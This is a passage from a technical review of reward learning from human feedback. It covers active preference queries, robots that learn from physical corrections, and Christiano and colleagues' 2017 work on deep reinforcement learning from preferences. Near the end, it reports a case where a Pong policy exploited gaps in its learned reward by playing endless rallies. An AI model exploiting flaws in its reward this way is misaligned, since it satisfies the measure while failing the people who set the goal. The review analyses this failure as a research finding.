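| A or the lower path | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| A or A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Information gain ranks the pair of identical trajectories last, while volume removal ranks it first. Even asking users to choose between A and B yields only about half a bit, because users with weights (0, −1) or (0, −2) would often answer incorrectly. If the user's rationality coefficient were 2 instead of 1, the same question would yield 0.83 bits. Information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal and has a similar guarantee for choosing questions greedily. The guarantee is more meaningful for information gain, because a question that teaches the robot nothing adds nothing to the total.

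The calculation relies on the noisily rational model, in which a question is easy when the two trajectories' rewards are far apart. People may also find a question hard because the trajectories differ in many ways at once, which the formula doesn't account for. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the user.

The first experiment compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly generated users. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. Its questions also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal's, though only slightly fewer than random questions did. Adding an "About Equal" answer reduced mistakes further and stopped pairs of identical trajectories from getting the top score.

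The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a reaching task with a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and the difference between the methods was significant in both simulated tasks. At the end of those tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues skipped this comparison on the real robot because planning its best trajectory took too much computation.

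This is good evidence for replacing volume removal, and the mixed order rules out practice at answering as the explanation. But the study had no random questions, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from good selection and how much from avoiding volume removal's worst questions. Participants had also ranked the features in plain language beforehand, which made their answers more consistent than a new user's might be.

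Bıyık and colleagues added a rule for when to stop. The robot weighs the information each question would yield against the burden of asking it, such as the user's time, and stops when no question is worth asking. In the mug example, suppose a question must yield more than 0.45 bits to be worth asking. The question "A or B?" meets that threshold. If the user answers A, the question that trades one unit of distance for three of height would yield about 0.40 bits, so the robot should stop if that is the best question left. The rule is optimal under the model, but someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this value on simulated users in their experiments.

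### Asking questions in batches

Selecting each question carefully can keep the user waiting. In Bıyık and Sadigh's *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), generating one question took an average of 79 seconds for the driving task and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in an earlier study had complained about how slow the robot was.

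A robot can choose ten questions at once and update its belief about the user's reward function only after the user has answered all of them. This allows several people with similar tastes to answer at the same time. The disadvantage is that the robot can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth question, so it needs more questions in total.

Taking the ten highest-scoring questions works badly because they are often nearly identical, so one answer would make the other nine redundant. The best method in the 2018 paper, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions. It finds the two most similar ones, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

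The 2024 paper added a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. For two questions with equal scores, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is zero for two copies of the same question, and it is a quarter lower at a similarity of 0.5 than at zero. Higher-scoring questions are more likely to be chosen. Finding the most probable set of ten exactly is too hard, so the program adds one question at a time. This method gave the best results in four of five simulated tasks, and successive elimination did best in the fifth, landing a spacecraft.

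Choosing questions in batches was much faster than choosing them one at a time. In the 2018 experiments, successive elimination took an average of four to six seconds per question, compared with 79 to 189 seconds for one-at-a-time selection. In the 2024 experiments, the batch methods took three to four seconds and one-at-a-time selection took 36 to 146. Part of this saving came from using a fixed list, because the batch programs chose from 500,000 pairs made in advance, while the one-at-a-time program built each pair from scratch, as Sadigh's had done. Both papers acknowledge this but argue that one-at-a-time selection would still be slower because it has to update the belief after every answer.

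The number of extra questions that batching requires is harder to determine. Bıyık and Sadigh proved that two of their batch methods need at most b times as many questions as the earlier guarantee allows, where b is the batch size. With batches of ten and ε = 0.05, the limit is 30 times as many questions as the best strategy needs. This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that nine of every ten questions are worthless. In a simple simulation where the program could produce any combination of features, one-at-a-time selection needed the fewest questions, random selection needed the most, and batches were in between.

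Selecting questions one at a time worked poorly on the spacecraft and tossing tasks, even when the researchers measured progress by the number of questions rather than by time. They attributed this to the search for new trajectories getting stuck, which is a serious weakness in the 2017 method. Building questions from scratch had worked better than choosing from a fixed list in Sadigh's driving test, but on these tasks, choosing from a list of 500,000 trajectory pairs was faster and more reliable.

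Both papers also describe a study in which ten people answered 150 questions each for driving and for tossing. The program learned sensible driving after about 70 questions and reasonable tossing after about 100. Drivers' preferences were again very similar, although one participant would rather hit the other car than leave the road. Preferences varied more in the tossing task because participants could aim for either of two baskets. So the method can pick up differences between people when the task allows for them. However, it needed far more questions than the ten in Sadigh's study, and the batch study still used volume removal.

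### Whether chosen questions beat random ones

When a reward has a few known features, choosing queries carefully usually works better than asking random ones. The results are less consistent for more complicated rewards. Even in the early work, Wilson and colleagues saw a large advantage over random queries on some simulated tasks and almost none on others, and Christiano and colleagues found that their selection method sometimes made learning worse.

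The most direct test with people is in Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues' *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023). Ten users taught a Fetch robot to play mini-golf. Each user privately scored eight targets, and the robot had to learn which shots were good from the user's comparisons. The robot varied only the speed and angle of the shot and was not given the targets' locations. Each user answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 random ones, in mixed order. From each set, the robot learned a reward function that didn't have to be a weighted sum of features.

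After training on questions it selected, the robot correctly predicted 74% of users' answers to a separate set of random questions, compared with 62% after training on random questions. Users rated its final shot 6.9 out of 9, compared with 5.1 after random training. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05). The test is small, with five prediction questions per user, but it is more convincing than a simulation because real people may make mistakes that don't fit the model the robot uses to select questions.

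The same study shows that choosing questions well can't make up for a poor reward model. A robot that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of speed and angle learned from a third set of 15 questions, also chosen by information gain. A weighted sum always favours an extreme shot, so the robot could not learn to aim for targets in the middle. It predicted 62% of answers and earned an average rating of 3.4, well below the robot that had a flexible model and random questions.

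In the simulations, choosing a question by information gain with the flexible model took about 83 seconds, while choosing one at random took less than a thousandth of a second. If a user can answer in ten seconds, they could answer eight random questions in the time it takes to choose one by information gain. Comparing the methods after fifteen questions each makes sense when the user's attention is scarce and computing time isn't, but it favors information gain too much when someone is waiting next to the robot.

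Requiring one trajectory in each pair to be the robot's current best guess removes most of the delay, because the program only has to choose the other, which took 0.12 seconds. In the driving and swimming simulations, this version also reduced regret fastest at first because it didn't ask about trajectories that were clearly bad. The full search eventually did better on the driving task. *APReL* includes five rules for choosing questions, among them volume removal, information gain, and two that aim to find the best trajectory without learning the whole reward function. That is enough for a robot that only needs one good way to carry a mug past a laptop, since it doesn't have to learn how the user would rank the bad ones.

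The choice of test set can also determine which method of selecting questions appears best. A car given random controls mostly wobbles back and forth, and a robot arm moving at random usually misses the object it should toss. Testing on such trajectories favours a program trained on random questions, because it was trained on similar ones. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues warn that random selection can then look as good as careful selection, or better, so they tested the programs on a deliberately varied set of trajectories. This is reasonable if every kind of motion matters equally, but a robot in use mostly has to choose between fairly good plans, which neither test set represents well.

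Information gain can work less well when the robot can't predict exactly what its questions will compare. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) simulates devices that assist a person's movement, where the robot can't know a trajectory's features in advance because they depend on how the user's body responds. When the robot's predictions are poor, a question that looks informative may produce a different comparison from the one planned. Park and Collins's method therefore also learns to predict the body's response, and favours questions that will make later ones more informative. With simulated users, it learned the reward significantly more efficiently than information gain did. The simulations assume two minutes per question, so 200 questions would take a real user nearly seven hours.

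Information gain is also difficult to compute for neural networks, because it requires a sample of plausible reward functions, and a network has far too many weights to sample directly. Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the uncertainty in only a few combinations of the weights. On standard simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and it ran much faster.

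Other recent work still uses information gain to choose questions but changes which questions the robot can ask. *CRED* (2026) treats generating good trajectory pairs as a major unsolved problem and designs the environment as well as the motions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons to learn only some of the features. The robot decides in advance which features a question should be about and assumes the user will pay attention to them. If the robot already knew how far to keep the mug from the laptop, it might ask only about height.

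The case for careful query selection is weaker for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares careful and random selection on equal budgets when a model is trained directly on comparisons between its own answers. Careful selection had trouble improving on random selection. A modern language model has already learned a great deal before this training starts, and its own answers provide a rich set of comparisons. A robot that starts with a uniform belief over five weights has much more to gain from its first few questions.

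## Physical corrections as evidence about the robot's objective

Preference queries take up the user's time, and the robot does no useful work while it waits for an answer. Someone working beside a robot arm may already be giving it evidence without being asked, by pushing it whenever it does something they don't like. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that robots should learn from these pushes. People push a robot on purpose, because its motion is wrong. The robot chose that motion to maximise its reward function, so the reward function must be wrong too.

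Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. The usual method is impedance control, which makes the arm act like a spring, as Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains. The arm gives way when someone pushes it, which keeps people safe, and returns to its planned path when they let go. If the arm is carrying coffee over a laptop, the user has to hold it to one side until the mug has passed, or it will swing back over the keyboard. Other controllers stop the arm on contact, or let it go limp so that the person can guide it. None of these methods changes the reward function, so the robot will make the same mistake on its next trip.

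In Jain and colleagues' experiments, users corrected a robot's plan and the robot changed its reward weights in response, but the benefit came the next time it did the task. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to get the current task right, so it had to update its weights and plan a new path while the arm was still moving.

### Hidden weights and observed pushes

At each moment the robot applies torques to its joints, the person may add torques of their own, and the arm moves according to the sum. The robot tries to maximise

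(weights · features) − λ × (size of the push)²

The second term penalises the user's effort, so the robot aims to do the task well without help. The person knows the weights but the robot does not, which makes this a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which the robot has to act while part of the situation is hidden. The weights are the hidden part, and the pushes are observations that depend on them.

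To interpret a push, Bajcsy and colleagues apply the noisily rational model to forces:

P(push | weights) ∝ exp(Q)

Q is the total reward that would follow from the combined torques if the robot acted perfectly from then on. Someone who cares about the laptop is fairly likely to push the mug sideways, away from it, while someone who cares only about height is not, so a sideways push is evidence for a weight on distance. If the robot instead treated pushes as random, every push would be equally likely under all weights, and the robot would learn nothing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version of this work, uses this to show that the older approach fits into the same mathematics with a different assumption about people.

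An exact solution is out of reach for a real arm. With seven joints, the robot has to keep track of seven positions, seven speeds and all the weights, and Losey and colleagues cite a solver that could not finish a toy problem with four dimensions in a second. They make four approximations:

- The robot acts as if it will know the true weights at the next moment. It therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants, whereas a robot that selects its own queries does little else.
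- It keeps only the most probable weights, and no record of how sure it is of them. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, argue that a robot should also know what it does not know.
- It plans one whole trajectory, instead of working out the best torque for every possible situation. Impedance control then moves the arm along that trajectory, so the arm still gives way to a push.
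- It reads the push as a request for a different trajectory, which saves it from computing Q.

To measure how much these approximations hurt performance, Losey and colleagues simulated a robot simple enough to also run a slower method that uses only the first of them. The robot was a single point moving in a plane, with one unknown weight that could take two values. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the slower method had a normalised regret of 0.55 and the fast one 0.62. Plain impedance control did much worse than either. This is somewhat reassuring, but a seven-jointed arm is far more complex than a point with one unknown weight.

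### From a push to new weights

The robot feels a force at one moment, but the features describe the whole path. It therefore has to guess what path the user had in mind, which it does by spreading the push along the plan:

intended trajectory = planned trajectory + μ A⁻¹ × push

The number μ sets how far the path moves, and the matrix A determines how the change spreads. Losey and colleagues use a matrix that ties each waypoint to its neighbours. Without those ties, only the waypoint under the user's hand would move, leaving a spike in the path. Suppose the path has five waypoints with fixed ends, and a push moves the middle one by 10 centimetres. The waypoints on either side move by 5 centimetres each, and the mug still reaches its original destination.

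The robot now has two trajectories to compare. It assumes that the intended one earns a high reward without being too far from the plan:

P(intended trajectory | weights) ∝ exp(R(intended) − λ × |intended − planned|²)

To turn this into a proper probability, the robot would have to divide by the total over every trajectory the user might have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that total by looking only near the planned trajectory, where it comes to about exp(R(planned)). Because the reward is a weighted sum, the probability becomes

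exp(weights · (features of intended − features of planned) − λ × |intended − planned|²)

They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the robot's starting weights, following a bell curve whose variance is α. Taking logarithms, the most probable weights after one push are those that maximise

weights · (features of intended − features of planned) − |weights − old weights|² / (2α)

The effort term has disappeared because it doesn't depend on the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

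new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended − features of planned)

Each later push adds another term of the same form. The researchers have to choose α, which acts as a step size. The choice matters because the first part of the expression grows without limit as the weights grow, and only the assumption about the starting weights keeps the answer finite.

Apart from the step size, this is the preference perceptron from coactive learning, as Bajcsy and colleagues point out, though they reached it from a different starting point. In coactive learning the user supplies the improved trajectory, while here the robot infers it from a force, possibly incorrectly.

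Suppose the robot has the weights (0, −1) and is carrying the mug along path B, with features (1, 1). The user pushes the arm away from the laptop. The arm rises a little as it swings out, so the intended trajectory has features (2, 1.3). With a step size of 1,

(0, −1) + (2, 1.3) − (1, 1) = (1, −0.7)

After one push, path A, with features (3, 2), scores 1.6 and B scores 0.3, so the robot switches to A if it still can. But the user's true weight on height is −1, which the robot had exactly right before the push. The robot now underestimates how much height matters because the arm happened to rise during the push.

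The robot replans the whole path, including the part it has already covered. Losey and colleagues designed it this way so that the user could feel whether the robot still planned to go the wrong way. If every new plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would never pull against the user's hand.

A simpler robot could adopt the intended trajectory as its new plan without changing its weights. Losey and O'Malley (2019) developed a method of this general kind, which updates the path in a single step without replanning. In Losey and colleagues' simulation of a cup and a laptop, a robot that learned weights avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. A robot that only deformed its path needed more corrections and more effort from the user. Learned weights also affect later parts of the path, so after a push away from one laptop, a robot that has learned a weight on distance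 will also give a second laptop more room.

### The 2017 study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed JACO2 arm with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control and could not learn.

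Participants pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned, and its path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other robot. However, they found the learning robot no more predictable than the other, which acted like a spring, so people knew what would happen when they let go. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot seemed to "fall into another mode".

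The size of the advantage isn't surprising, since a person has to hold a robot that always returns to the wrong path away from it for most of a 15-second trip. The study shows that the update works on a real arm with real, imprecise pushes, but it doesn't show that pushing teaches a robot better than demonstrating the task or answering its questions.

The researchers also made the learning problem much easier than it would be in a home. They chose the objective themselves and showed participants both the robot's original path and the desired one, because they had no other way to measure success. A person who has just seen the right path can probably push more accurately than one who only feels that the mug is too close. The robot had just two features, its speed and the one that needed correcting. Only the second feature's weight had to change, so a push could not teach the robot anything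 false about another feature. The researchers also measured task performance only on the second feature. The study therefore could not detect the mistake about height in the mug example.

Bajcsy and colleagues note that the method cannot learn preferences about timing, such as slowing down near the laptop, without a different way of inferring the intended trajectory.

### Learning about one feature at a time

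Losey and colleagues call the mistake about height unintended learning. It is hard to avoid when someone pushes an arm with seven joints, because almost any push changes several features at once. The user can undo the mistake by pushing the mug back down, which in the example would require another change of −0.3 in height, but this takes effort and may change something else.

The same research group proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). The robot assumes that the user wants to change one feature at a time, works out which one, and updates only that feature's weight. Ideally, it would calculate how adjusting each weight separately would change its best path, then pick the weight whose effect looked most like the push. This takes too long while the arm is moving, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own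 feature. The robot can then put all the features on a common scale and update the weight of whichever one changed most.

In the mug example, distance changed by 1 and height by 0.3, so the robot updates only distance and its weights become (1, −1). The weight on height stays correct, but the robot's choices are not immediately better than if it had updated both features. Only the ratio between the weights affects what the robot does, and the user would accept up to 2 extra units of height for one more unit of distance. A robot that updated both features would have weights of (1, −0.7) and accept about 1.4 units, while one with (1, −1) would accept only 1. The mistaken change to the height weight partly offsets a distance weight that is still too low. After a second push with the same effect, updating both features would give weights of (2, −0.4), and the robot would accept 5 units of height.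 Updating one feature at a time would give (2, −1), which are the user's own weights.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both robots behaved identically. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person's own body, the person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated all features at once, and 3.56 if it updated one feature at a time.

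The study with people had twelve participants, eleven with technical backgrounds. The robot's objective had three features: path length, the cup's height above the table, and the cup's angle. In one task, the robot's only error was holding the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers again set the objective and told participants which rule the robot was using.

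| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Final error in cup angle | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Final error in height | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

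The rule assumes that people want to change one feature at a time, yet it worked better when two features were wrong than when only one was. It could handle two errors because a push lasts many time steps, and the robot can choose a different feature at each. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as teaching becomes more complicated, but they don't explain why it did worse on height in the easier task. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The rule would then have changed the weight on the angle, which was already correct, and ignored the height.

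Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot interpreted their corrections better and left them less to undo. But they pushed just as hard and for just as long, and the arm's paths were about equally good. Any benefit would have to come from using the robot's more accurate weights on a later task, which the study did not include. Choosing a single feature also doesn't help when a person is correcting something that no feature describes. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addressed that problem the same year.

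### Asking the user to say what they mean

A robot can use the user's speech to work out which feature a push is about, instead of guessing. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the 2017 update with speech. A language model receives the user's words, a description of the scene and the change in features that the push caused. It marks the features the user seems to mean, suggests how much each weight should change, and rates its confidence. When its confidence is high, its suggestion largely determines the new weight. When the user only says something vague, such as "be careful", the push counts for more. In the mug example, "keep it away from the laptop" would indicate that the robot should leave its weight on height unchanged.

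In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, the average error in the learned weights was 0.59 from pushes alone. It fell to 0.30 when the program used speech only to select the relevant features, and to 0.08 with the full method. In a simulated robot-arm task, selecting features barely helped, reducing the error from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method reached 0.044. So identifying the relevant features is sometimes only a small part of the problem. The robot also has to estimate how much the user cares about them, which is hard to judge from the size of a push.

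Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. The error was 0.46 with the combined method, 0.58 with steering corrections alone and 0.57 with speech alone. These differences were significant (p < 0.05) but much smaller than with the artificial user, whose phrases corresponded neatly to features. The participants said things like "move to the right lane" instead, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. They found the combined method easier to understand than steering alone but, as in the 2017 study, not significantly more predictable.

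Speech also slows the robot down. Recording, transcription and two calls to a language model took roughly three to six seconds per correction, which would be a large part of the 15-second trips in the 2017 study. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models could reduce this to less than one second.

### Pushes that belong together

The 2017 derivation treats each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this fails badly. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong part of a table, and the user can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the right place squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone will infer that the user doesn't mind what happens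 to the bag.

The robot could wait and compare the final trajectory with the original one, but then it couldn't improve during the task. The final trajectory may also be a poor example, because a person who can hold only one arm may never get everything right at once.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes so far. For each candidate set of weights, the program adds up the rewards of the trajectories the pushes produced, giving recent ones more influence, and subtracts a penalty for effort. It then compares this total with the best that any sequence of the same number of pushes could achieve under those weights. Because of this comparison, briefly distorting the bag of groceries is only weak evidence that the user doesn't care about it, since even a perfect teacher who did care would have to distort it for a moment.

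Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow because the program has to decide both when each push should come and what it should be. Li and colleagues therefore compute the sequences before the task starts, for a fixed list of candidate weights, so the robot only has to look up the results during the task.

Nine people tried the grocery task with two real arms, five times each. The robot had three candidate reward functions to choose from, and these are the percentages of attempts in which it picked the right one:

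| How the robot used the pushes | Correct |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| Final trajectory only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

With three candidates, a random guess would be right a third of the time, so the robot that treated each push separately had learned nothing useful. In some cases it started with the right answer and moved away from it as it received more pushes. However, Li and colleagues chose a task in which treating pushes separately is especially misleading. In an online experiment, 15 people corrected simulated robots with the arrow keys. When they corrected only one robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence of corrections. Considering pushes together would probably help less when someone is correcting one arm moving a mug than when they are correcting two arms handling a bag.

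### Whether a push means the robot is wrong

All these methods keep the 2017 assumption that people push the robot when it is making a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption directly in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and corrected it whenever they saw fit. Each shape belonged in the hole of its own colour, so the correct placement didn't depend on personal preference. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. The researchers also varied how easy it was to tell from the arm's early movement where it was heading. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed script.

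People watching the bad robot tended to let mistakes pass (p < 0.0001), while people watching the good one were more likely to correct it when it was about to succeed (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust a good robot too much and a bad one too little. People were also more sensitive to poor motions from the good robot, provided they could follow what it was doing.

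This is a problem for the argument that a push shows the reward function is wrong. Missed corrections do little harm to the 2017 method, which updates its weights only when someone pushes, but they matter more for methods that treat the absence of a push as approval. Unnecessary corrections do mislead the 2017 method, and in this study the competent robot received them. If people behave the same way as a single robot improves, later pushes will be less reliable than early ones, and the robot should probably learn from them more cautiously. The study did not test this, because it kept each robot's ability fixed.

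Wang and colleagues did confirm another common assumption, that more precise corrections take more physical effort. This gives the 2017 method only limited support, because the effort term drops out of its update.

The timing of a push may be informative. The update rule compares what the robot planned to do next with what the user wanted, but does not use what the robot was doing before the push. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses the motion both before and after the push to form comparisons like those in preference learning. After the push, the corrected motion should score higher than the planned one at each of 30 matching points. Before the push, each moment should score lower than the one before it, assuming that people step in after watching things get steadily worse. A variant lets the score rise to a peak before it falls.

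The data were 876 corrections from the 2025 experiment, though Wang gives the number of participants as 120, twice the number in the 2025 paper. Small neural networks learned to score the robot's behaviour from these comparisons, and Wang tested the scores in two ways. Comparisons from after the push were best for inferring where the user wanted the shape to go, with an error of 0.07 on a scale where zero is perfect. Comparing the two motions only as wholes, which is closest to the 2017 approach, gave an error of 0.70, and doing so with a weighted sum instead of a network gave 1.70. Comparisons from before the push were best for predicting how soon the user would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point comparisons from after it. Using both kinds together gave good results on both tests, including with people whose corrections the networks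 had not seen.

The gap between 0.07 and 0.70 suggests that the earlier methods discard much of the information in a correction. The forecasting result is harder to use because the program needed to know the correct goal to make its predictions, and a robot that already knew the goal would have less need of a correction. The networks' inputs also describe only the current motion and omit the robot's record of success, which the 2025 study found affects when people step in. Wang has not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so nobody knows whether they would reduce how often a person has to push it.

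## The 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

The robotics methods described so far mostly learn reward weights for a few features that researchers chose in advance. Christiano and colleagues replaced these features with a neural network that learns the reward function from hundreds or thousands of quick comparisons between one- to two-second clips of trajectories. A second network, the policy, learns to act by reinforcement learning, using the first network's output as its reward.

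"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" aimed to let ordinary people teach tasks that they can recognise but not demonstrate, on large problems and with little feedback. The main obstacle was the amount of feedback, because deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience and nobody can judge all of it. With a separate reward network, a person judges less than 1% of the experience and the network scores the rest.

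### Three processes running at once

Three processes run in parallel, without waiting for one another:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person, who chooses the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward network trains on the comparisons collected so far.

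As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour, and the person's next answers cover them. But the reward function keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, although these need a lot of experience.

Unlike Wilson and colleagues' snippets, the two clips in a pair usually start from different situations, so one may look better only because the robot was already in a better position. People judging the Atari clips were instructed to ignore how the player got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

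### Fitting the reward network

The network gives each time step a number, and a clip's reward is the sum of these numbers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the two sums into a probability that the person will prefer clip 1. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, added up over all comparisons:

loss = −[μ₁ × log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ × log P(clip 2 preferred)]

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards "can't tell" answers.

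Suppose two clips of the mug have the same total rewards as trajectories A and B, and the user picks A. A network that had learned the user's true reward function would give this answer a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. A network that scored clips by height alone would give it a probability of 0.27, for a loss of 1.31. Training moves the network towards the user's true reward function. In the robot experiments, a clip contained 15 to 60 time steps, so the network also has to learn from many comparisons which moments in a clip made it better.

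Summing rewards over time steps limits what the network can express. For example, if the network's input covers only the current time step, no sum of its outputs can represent a reward that depends only on the robot's closest approach to an obstacle. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network with memory could handle rewards that depend on the past, but they did not use one.

The 10% allowance for random answers limits the damage from mistakes. If the user picks B by accident, the network with the correct reward function has a loss of 2.38, rather than the 3.05 it would have without the allowance. The allowance also caps the loss from any one answer at 3.0. Otherwise, the loss would keep growing with the gap in predicted reward between the clips, and a few mistakes on obvious questions could distort the learned reward function.

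The program trains an ensemble of three reward networks, puts their outputs on a common scale and averages them. Each network trains on a different random sample of the comparisons, so their outputs tend to differ where there is little data. The program also holds back about 37% of the data from each network to check that it isn't just memorising the answers.

### Choosing clips by disagreement

The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and uses each network to predict which clip the person would prefer. It then shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

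Three of the weight vectors from the earlier mug example, (2, −1), (2, 0) and (0, −1), can stand in for the three networks. They give probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.27 that the user prefers A to B, with a variance of 0.11. For the question about the lower path, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.01. For a pair of identical trajectories, every network predicts 0.5 and the variance is zero, so the rule avoids the problem that volume removal has with such pairs.

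Three networks are a very small sample of the reward functions that could explain the answers. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the robot's behaviour.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

The first experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. Each task came with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure success. They also removed other clues, such as episodes ending when the robot fell over. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though training was less stable. Answers from a program that was always correct were one to two times as efficient as human answers. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the method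 did slightly better than learning from the true reward.

On a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback clearly worked better than feedback from the program, because the instructions asked people to prefer clips of the robot standing upright. The true reward included a similar bonus for being upright, but it was less useful.

Contractors who knew nothing about the method gave most of this feedback, taking three to five seconds per question. They followed instructions rather than their own tastes. For the hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved farther to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. The experiments therefore show that the network can recover a goal the researchers already knew, using answers from people who had been told that goal. This is easier than learning what a user wants when nobody has written it down.

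The robotics tasks were also an easy test of learning without hand-made features, because their true rewards were second-degree polynomials of the network's inputs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model would have been enough. The Atari games were a harder test because the network had to learn from screen images, with the score blacked out.

The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. When the program answered instead, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, but it never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. A set of human answers was often about as useful as a set from the program that was 40% smaller. On the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing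 a car, while the game counts only cars passed. On Qbert, the method failed to beat the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of that game are confusing and hard to judge.

In the best-known result, a simulated hopping robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, although nobody had a reward function for the task. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a car learned to drive alongside other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. The method was designed for tasks like these, but the researchers gave all of this feedback themselves. The experiments with contractors show that outsiders can answer such questions, but they don't establish whether an outsider could have taught the backflip.

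### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time, while the program answered the comparison questions. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did worse still. The reward network learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up endless rallies that repeated the same movements. The reward network had learned from early play, in which such rallies presumably never occurred. This is a strong reason to keep asking for comparisons while the robot learns. The robotics methods are less prone to this problem because their reward function is a weighted sum of a few features, which can change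 in fewer ways outside the range of the data, though it can still be wrong there.

Another test bears on Daniel and colleagues' argument that ratings carry more information than comparisons. The researchers trained the reward network on the exact total reward of each clip, which is better than any rating a person could give. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, neither type of feedback was consistently better. The result shows that more informative feedback can be harder for a neural network to use. It doesn't contradict Daniel and colleagues' experiment, which used a different statistical model.

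Clips also worked much better than single frames. Longer clips were more useful per question but less useful per frame. People needed a moment to understand any scene, and beyond a certain clip length, their answering time grew in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

### What the feedback cost

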